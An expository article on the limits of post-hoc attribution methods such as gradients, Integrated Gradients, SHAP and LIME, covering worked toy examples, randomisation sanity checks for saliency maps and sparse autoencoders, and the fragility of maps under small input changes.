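# Limits of post-hoc explanation methods as evidence about model behaviour and generalisation

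## What attribution methods compute and what they are asked to show

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, computed after training without changing the model. Such explanations are needed because most widely used models, especially neural networks, consist of a very large set of numbers adjusted during training to fit examples, and nobody can read the reasons for an output from those numbers. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this ante-hoc explanation in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

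The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. The features might be the words of an email, the entries in a medical record or the pixels of a photograph. For images, software usually draws the numbers over the picture as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

People want attributions for different reasons. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". Developers want to find bugs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A single attribution bears much more directly on the prediction than on the model, but people often cite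 it to justify trusting both.

In what follows, $f(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, typically its score for one class. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. A very small function can serve to compare the methods:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0).$$

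The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and nothing about the function is hidden.

### Methods that use the gradient

The gradient is the oldest and cheapest attribution for neural networks. Simonyan and colleagues used it to draw saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Each feature gets the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount:

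$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For the example, the two derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, so the attribution at (1, 1) is (1, 2). A small change in $x_2$ there changes the output about twice as much as the same change in $x_1$.

A gradient can be zero for a feature that determines the output, a problem usually called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

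Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$, this gives $w_i x_i$, which is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. For other models it is an approximation, which *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. On the example it gives (1, 2) again, because both inputs equal 1. These sum to 3, but the real change is 1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat et al., 2017) points out that if black is encoded as 0, multiplying by the input always gives a black ball on a white background zero attribution, however much the model depends on it.

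Their own method addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. They conjectured that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images a person cannot tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore makes $n$ copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

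With many samples, the example gives $(1 + \sigma^2,\ 2)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of $f$, which here is $x_1(x_2^2 + \sigma^2)$. This identity fails for some versions of SmoothGrad, which take absolute values before averaging. Either way, the map is clearer because it describes something different. Whether the blurred function is a good stand-in for the deployed one is a separate question.

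Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivatives there are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, and their integrals are 1/3 and 2/3. These add up to 1, the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. In general, the attributions sum to this difference, a property called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the baseline is a set of inputs, they sum to the model's output minus its average output over that set.

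Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and record in a grid, called a feature map, how strongly each filter responds at each place. The method takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, adds the weighted maps and drops negative values:

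$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Grad-CAM then upsamples the coarse grid $L$ to the size of the image. It does not satisfy completeness at the pixel level, and it cannot be applied to $x_1x_2^2$ because that function has no feature maps.

### Methods that remove or replace features

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. In general,

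$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ set to } x'_i).$$

Setting either feature of the example to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature an attribution of 1. The attributions sum to 2 because occlusion credits each feature with the full effect, which requires both.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides that joint credit. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a group's winnings among players. The features are the players. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and each feature receives its average effect on joining:

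$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features there are two orders. If $x_1$ joins first, the output goes from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(1,0) = 0$, and $x_2$ then brings it to 1. In the other order $x_1$ brings the 1. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

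The formula does not define "present", and most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. To simplify the computation, they allow an approximation that treats the features as independent and fills in missing values from the dataset as a whole or, more crudely, from the average input. The calculation above used the fixed baseline (0, 0). When features are correlated, these choices can produce different attributions, and some evaluate the model on combinations that never occur. Suppose $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in a dataset. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) never appear in it, but the SHAP values still depend on the model's outputs for those inputs.

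LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It proceeds as follows:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, each switched on or off.
2. Generate many variants with some parts switched off, and run the model on each.
3. Weight the variants by their closeness to the original.
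4. Fit a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and report its weights.

In symbols LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $z'$ is the on/off description of the variant $z$, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The example has only four variants, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose that each occurs once, that $D^2$ counts the features switched off and that $g$ has a constant term and no penalty. Both features then get the same weight, $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. That is about 0.73 for $\sigma = 1$; it approaches 1 in a narrow neighbourhood and 1/2 in a wide one. Lundberg and Lee found the particular weighting under which this regression returns Shapley values exactly.

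The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. No set of patches can explain this model, because the tone is a property of the whole image.

### One function, several correct attributions

| Method | Attribution at (1, 1) | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | 3 | Rate of change for a tiny step |
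| Input times gradient | (1, 2) | 3 | Linear estimate of the loss if a feature went to 0 |
| SmoothGrad | (1 + σ², 2) | 3 + σ² | Average rate of change among noisy copies |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | Change accumulated on the straight line from (0, 0) |
| SHAP | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | Average effect of adding a feature, over both orders |
| LIME | equal, between 1/2 and 1 | 1 to 2 | Slopes of the best linear fit to four on/off variants |
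| Occlusion | (1, 1) | 2 | Loss when one feature alone goes to 0 |

Someone who wants to know whether $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$ will conclude from Integrated Gradients that it matters twice as much and from SHAP that it matters equally. Neither result is an error, and more computation would not make them agree, because the methods measure different things. Even one method gives different results when the input is compared with a different baseline. If the baseline changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients returns (0, 1), since $x_1$ no longer differs from its reference value. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with $x_1x_2$ under the heading "disagreement without error". Methods also disagree on real models, which are too complex for a short formula to show why.

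The basic problem is that attribution has too few constraints. Wang and colleagues observe that $d$ unknown attributions must account for only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of attributions would fit. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

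Such axioms exclude some attributions but do not determine a unique one. Completeness excludes (1, 2) and (1, 1) as divisions of the example's output, but accepts both (0.9, 0.1) and (1/2, 1/2). Adding more axioms can leave a single method within some class of methods, as Lundberg and Lee prove for Shapley values once the value function is fixed. The original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients had counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class. Someone must still choose the axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2), and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

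### Faithfulness, stability, shortcuts and distribution shift

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Every attribution in the table is faithful to $x_1x_2^2$ in the sense that it correctly measures the quantity it is defined to measure. An attribution becomes unfaithful when someone uses it to answer a question about a different quantity. For example, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.21 to the output. The gradient predicts an increase of 0.2, but a reader who mistook the 2/3 from Integrated Gradients for a rate of change would predict 0.067.

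An explanation that looks right to a person may still be unfaithful to the model. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This criterion favours the wrong map when a model relies on the background. Another test is to delete the highlighted features and see whether the output drops, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that it may drop only because the network has never seen anything like the damaged image.

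Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly and the output does not. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but its gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both gradients are faithful, because the function switches from returning one feature to returning the other. Instability therefore does not prove that an explanation is wrong, but it does make an explanation computed at one point a poor guide to nearby points.

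The main reason to look inside a model that already scores well on tests is to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that uses the ID can do very well on held-out test data, because those data come from the same source and contain the same correlation. Anyone who saw "patient ID" at the top of an attribution would know that something was wrong.

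Generalisation is how well a model performs on data it was not trained on. Testing on held-out examples from the original source measures in-distribution generalisation. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, such as new kinds of input or different labels for familiar inputs. Shortcuts are especially fragile under distribution shift. For example, a model that relies on patient numbers may fail at a new hospital, which will number its patients differently.

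### Five claims that an attribution may support

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. A doctor or developer who sees that list might draw any of these conclusions, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. For this patient, sneezing raised the flu score, by the method's own measure.
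2. If this patient's record had been a little different, the score would have changed accordingly.
3. Across this hospital's patients, the model relies mainly on symptoms.
4. The model will go on working at other hospitals.
5. Sneezing and flu are connected in the world in the way the attribution suggests.

The claim about this one output is almost a matter of definition. It requires a correct computation and a full statement of the output, features, baseline and method settings used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this purpose. Completeness can be used to check the arithmetic. Approximating the integral for $x_1x_2^2$ with ten evenly spaced points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, gives (0.385, 0.77). These values sum to 1.155 instead of 1, so ten points were too few.

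Testing a claim about behaviour near the input requires altering the record, running the model again and comparing the result with what the attribution predicted. The comparison holds only for the size of change tested. The gradient of 2 for $x_2$ was nearly right for a step of 0.1, but for a step of 1 it predicts a rise of 2 where the true rise is 3. Completeness does not remove the need for these tests. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that, for rich enough classes of models, complete methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at some questions about local behaviour.

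Claims about a whole dataset require attributions for a representative sample of it, because a feature's importance at one input may not hold at others. For the function $x_1x_2^2$, the gradient is (1, 2) at the point (1, 1), so $x_2$ ranks first, but it is (9, 6) at (1, 3), so $x_1$ ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns one third of the output to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$ wherever the output is not zero. Whether "the model relies on $x_2$" holds across the data therefore depends on the method as well as the model. Ribeiro and colleagues propose an algorithm that selects a varied set of cases for a person to inspect, which helps with sampling but not with choosing an attribution method.

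An attribution depends on the model, the input and the method's settings, but not on the true labels, so it cannot by itself show how well the model will perform on new data. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1x_2^2$ at one site and $x_1$ at another. The same model would be perfect at the first site, but at the second it would output 4 for the input (1, 2), where the right answer is 1. Its attributions for that input would be identical at both sites. A claim about performance on new data therefore needs labelled examples from the new setting, or an independent reason to believe that the features the model relies on will keep their connection to the label. The patient ID case works because it combines the attribution with the common knowledge that ID numbers do not carry over. When nobody can tell whether a highlighted feature is legitimate, the attribution alone gives little reason to predict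 either success or failure.

Claims about the world also need causal evidence, either from an experiment or from defensible assumptions about what causes what. Sarpong and Commey list interpretations in published applied work that no standard method supports without such assumptions. One is that a feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Editing a patient's record changes the model's input but not the patient. Deleting "sneezing" from the record may well lower the flu score, but a drug that stops the sneezing does not cure the flu.

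## Saliency maps that stay the same when the network is randomised

An attribution can be evidence about a model only if it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a network's learned weights, computed its saliency maps again and measured how much the maps had changed. If a method produces the same map for a network trained to recognise birds and for one with random weights, the map cannot explain how the trained network recognises birds.

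### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the main test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights (the numbers set in training) in the network's last layer, which produces the class scores. They then did the same to the layer before it, and so on down to the first layer, which takes in the pixels. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

The test on photographs used Inception v3, a classifier for the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, which was randomised in 17 stages. The test was repeated on two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

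In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained the small networks to reproduce more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

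They used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with the signs of the attributions kept.
- The same correlation on absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps.

As a calibration, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

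The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient known for its crisp pictures, failed it. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither method's maps changed, however many layers they randomised. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps from the trained and the fully random network were virtually indistinguishable.

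The "no change" result was partly due to a software error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf confirmed that a bug had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. After the fix, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was randomised.

For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if signs were kept, but stayed high if absolute values were used, and a person could still make out the bird after several stages. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the other factor is. Adebayo and colleagues got the same effect by multiplying an image by random vectors. Sundararajan and Taly replied that the signs carry meaning in Integrated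 Gradients, and that the method passes the test when they are kept.

In the label test, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake them for those of a legitimate model. This matters for claims about generalisation because the memorising network is a very clear case of failure on new data, and a person looking at its maps might not notice the failure.

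Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They attributed part of the resemblance to convolution itself. In a network with one small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform region, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

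### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Most convolutional networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the class score. At each ReLU, it passes the value $R$ arriving from above if the unit was active, and otherwise replaces it with 0. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, adds a condition: it also replaces $R$ with 0 when $R$ is negative. If $a$ is the unit's output, the value passed down is

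$$R' = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R.$$

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what the extra condition does. A toy case shows the mechanism. Take a patch of two pixels, $y = (y_1, y_2)$, and a network with output

$$f(y) = \sum_i V_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot y).$$

Let the filters $w_i$ be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each occurring twice, once with output weight $V_i = 1$ and once with $V_i = -1$. The two copies cancel, so the network's output and gradient are 0 for every patch. For the patch (1, 0), the active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Guided backpropagation discards their copies with $V_i = -1$ and adds those with $V_i = 1$, which gives (2, 0), the patch at twice the brightness. For the patch (0, 1) it gives (0, 2), so the map again reproduces the input even though the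 network does not respond to it.

Nie and colleagues prove that something similar happens with many random filters. If the entries of $w$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter, counting inactive ones as zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

Every active filter points partly in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive output weights, so these shared components add up, while the others cancel on average. In the ordinary gradient, the output weights are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise.

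Small filters help because fewer are needed to cover the possible directions. For a colour filter three pixels wide, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes in the whole image, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network gave with 64 filters.

Training changes the guided backpropagation map, but the map still doesn't explain the class. Trained early filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. The remaining outlines look like the features that mattered to the classification. To see which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of the VGG-16 network up to its last group of convolutional layers and randomised the layers after that, and the map hardly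 changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, but the guided backpropagation map still looked almost the same.

The problem extends to other methods that alter the backward pass. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a family that includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Several versions pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer uses

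$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Five layers turn (1, 0), which might stand for "cat", into about (0.502, 0.498), and (0, 1), for "dog", into about (0.498, 0.502). The results are almost identical, although the starting vector was the only thing that distinguished the two explanations. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices converges to a single direction. On real networks, they replaced the relevance at the top with random vectors, and for most of the altered methods the results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, converged only when they removed the mixing.

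This theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra condition makes the backward pass nonlinear. For that method, Sixt and colleagues rely on measurements and on the analysis by Nie and colleagues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that maps from altered backward passes can stay nearly identical under random weights. It interprets the maps as showing the input information used in a decision, not as scoring the inputs, and notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. If early layers discard part of an image, a map of what they keep could well help to detect them, but it would still give little information about why the network chose one class over another.

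### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A good saliency map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may well highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity may reflect the task rather than a defect in the method. ImageNet photographs raise the same difficulty because they usually show one centred object.

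They therefore built tasks on which a trained network's correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the picture from the first of two groups. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. In the example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and both objects for the random ones.

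The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores over many images, so it shows that guided backpropagation can pass the test but not how reliably. It is consistent with the theory, because Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with fully random ones, which also randomises the early layers where guided backpropagation gets its information. A convolutional network trained to disregard baboons may filter them out well before its last layer. Their result rules out the broad claim that the method is independent of the model, but not the narrower finding that the last layers barely affect the map.

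### What randomising from the top leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions that each map rated highest on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse in the weight test. Binder and colleagues concede that the blurring test is imperfect too, since it feeds the network unnatural images. It may also overrate guided backpropagation on photographs with a single object, where blurring the object's outline is likely to lower the score of whichever class the network chose.

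Their more general complaint is that the weight test rewards noise. One factor of the SSIM between two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, the $\sigma^2$ terms are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise to begin with, so part of the gradient's good showing may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

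A faithful map may also stay the same when the network is randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and if those layers do not respond to a stretch of lake or grass, no layer above them can. A faithful method should therefore give that region a low score both before and after. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the layers above them. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as a second group with the same number of activations, the second has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the first when the weights are random.

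Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, contain skip connections that carry values around a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' basic requirement that changing the model's behaviour should change the explanation. But they recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has any effect on a map, and never to rank the methods that pass.

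### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models have taken up the same idea. Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each word or word fragment (a token) by a long list of internal numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates each activation vector $x$ by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

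$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

An encoder computes the strengths $z_j$, known as latents, and a decoder stores the directions $d_j$. If a latent is active only on legal terms, for example, researchers may label it "legal language" and treat it as a concept the model uses. To label many thousands of latents, they prompt a language model to describe the texts that activate each one, then score each description by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

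Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed automated interpretability scores for transformers with random weights. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on copies with randomised weights, and on the same models before training. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh noise for every token.

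For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, because most words are rare, and that random layers preserve or even sharpen it. An autoencoder can then find real regularities that the transformer did not learn.

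Many latents in randomised models were active on only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average description score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high scores do not prove that autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

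Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model trained. They report that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on description and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact in the model without disturbing others. But the decoder directions in the baseline with these scores are random only at the start. Training can then move them, provided their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or above. Each direction can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, so the baseline can still learn a lot.

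Autoencoders with decoder directions fixed at their random values had editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. One type of autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations when fully trained, 79% when its directions could move a little and 58% when they could not move. The most worrying result was on probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text, because the fixed random directions scored 0.70, as high as full training. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with a given concept by chance.

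Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Random baselines are useful here mainly because they show how much of a score is possible without learning the features.

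### What a failure and a pass establish

If a map stays the same when randomisation has clearly changed the network's output and a correct map should have changed too, the method cannot be used to answer questions that depend on the randomised layers. For guided backpropagation, these layers include the last ones, which turn features into a choice of class, so its map of a bird is poor evidence about why the network classified the image as a bird. Sarpong and Commey attribute this failure to the altered backward rule and count it among the cases where someone uses a method for a question it was not designed to answer. The map may still show what the early layers respond to.

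Passing the randomisation test is necessary, since a method whose output is the same for every model cannot explain any of them. But a useless method can also pass, because the test detects only whether a map depends on the weights, not whether it depends on them in the right way. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting noise as a heatmap. Changing one weight would change the whole map, so the program would score almost perfectly, even though its map would not show which pixels matter.

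Passing the randomisation test is even weaker evidence about how a network will behave on new data. The test compares a trained network with a randomised one, but people who deploy a model usually need to tell a network that will keep working from one that relies on a shortcut. Both of those networks are trained, both may do well on held-out data, and a saliency method can pass the test on each without helping anyone tell them apart.

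## Near-identical inputs with different attributions

Whereas randomisation tests change the network, other tests keep the network fixed and change the image too slightly for a person to notice or for the predicted class to change. If the saliency map then highlights a different part of the image, neither map is good evidence about how the network treats images of that kind.

### Images that look alike

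In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou measured how much maps can change in this way. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly, and repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image they computed the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the class score back through the network according to how each unit's activation differs from its value on a reference image. They took absolute values and scaled each map to sum to 1, so only the relative importance of the pixels counted.

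Ghorbani and colleagues limited how much any pixel value could change, for example to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Within this limit, they compared random noise, which moved each pixel up or down by chance, with changes found by searching for the largest effect on the map. The network's label stayed the same in every case, and its confidence did not change significantly. They measured how similar the maps were before and after each change by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-rated pixels the two maps shared.

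Random noise of size 8 reduced this overlap to less than 30% on average for all three methods. The designed changes were far more effective on both measures. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disturb, and the CIFAR-10 images were less affected than the larger ImageNet ones. In one photograph of a trailer truck, a designed change moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, although the network still labelled the picture correctly.

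The result for random noise is less dramatic than it sounds. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas. A reader would usually draw the same conclusion from both maps about whether the network relied on the truck, but not about which exact pixels mattered. The large displacements came from a deliberate search, so they show that such changes are possible but not how common they are.

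Ghorbani and colleagues found the same weakness in influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. They tested a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers on 200 images. After a designed change of size 8 to each image, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case the network became more confident that a flower was a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

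### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays still

The gradient measures slope, and a function can change slope quickly while its value hardly changes. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + 0.01 \sin(10{,}000\,x_1),$$

which is $x_2$ plus a very fine ripple. Its gradient is $(100\cos(10{,}000\,x_1),\ 1)$. At $x_1 = 0$ this is (100, 1). Moving $x_1$ to 0.000314, or $\pi/10{,}000$, takes the sine through half a wave and back to zero. The output is the same as before, but the gradient is now (−100, 1). Halfway between these points the gradient is (0, 1), so $x_1$ appears to be irrelevant there. The output never rises by more than 0.01 along the way.

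Curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, records it. For a small enough change $\delta$ in the input,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

In the example, the one nonzero entry of $H$ reaches a magnitude of one million. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the boundaries. Images near a boundary are therefore the most likely to have unstable maps.

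Images also have many pixels, and small changes to them can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a score $g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function and the weight vector $w$ has a fixed length. A change $\delta$ alters every entry of the gradient by the same fraction,

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

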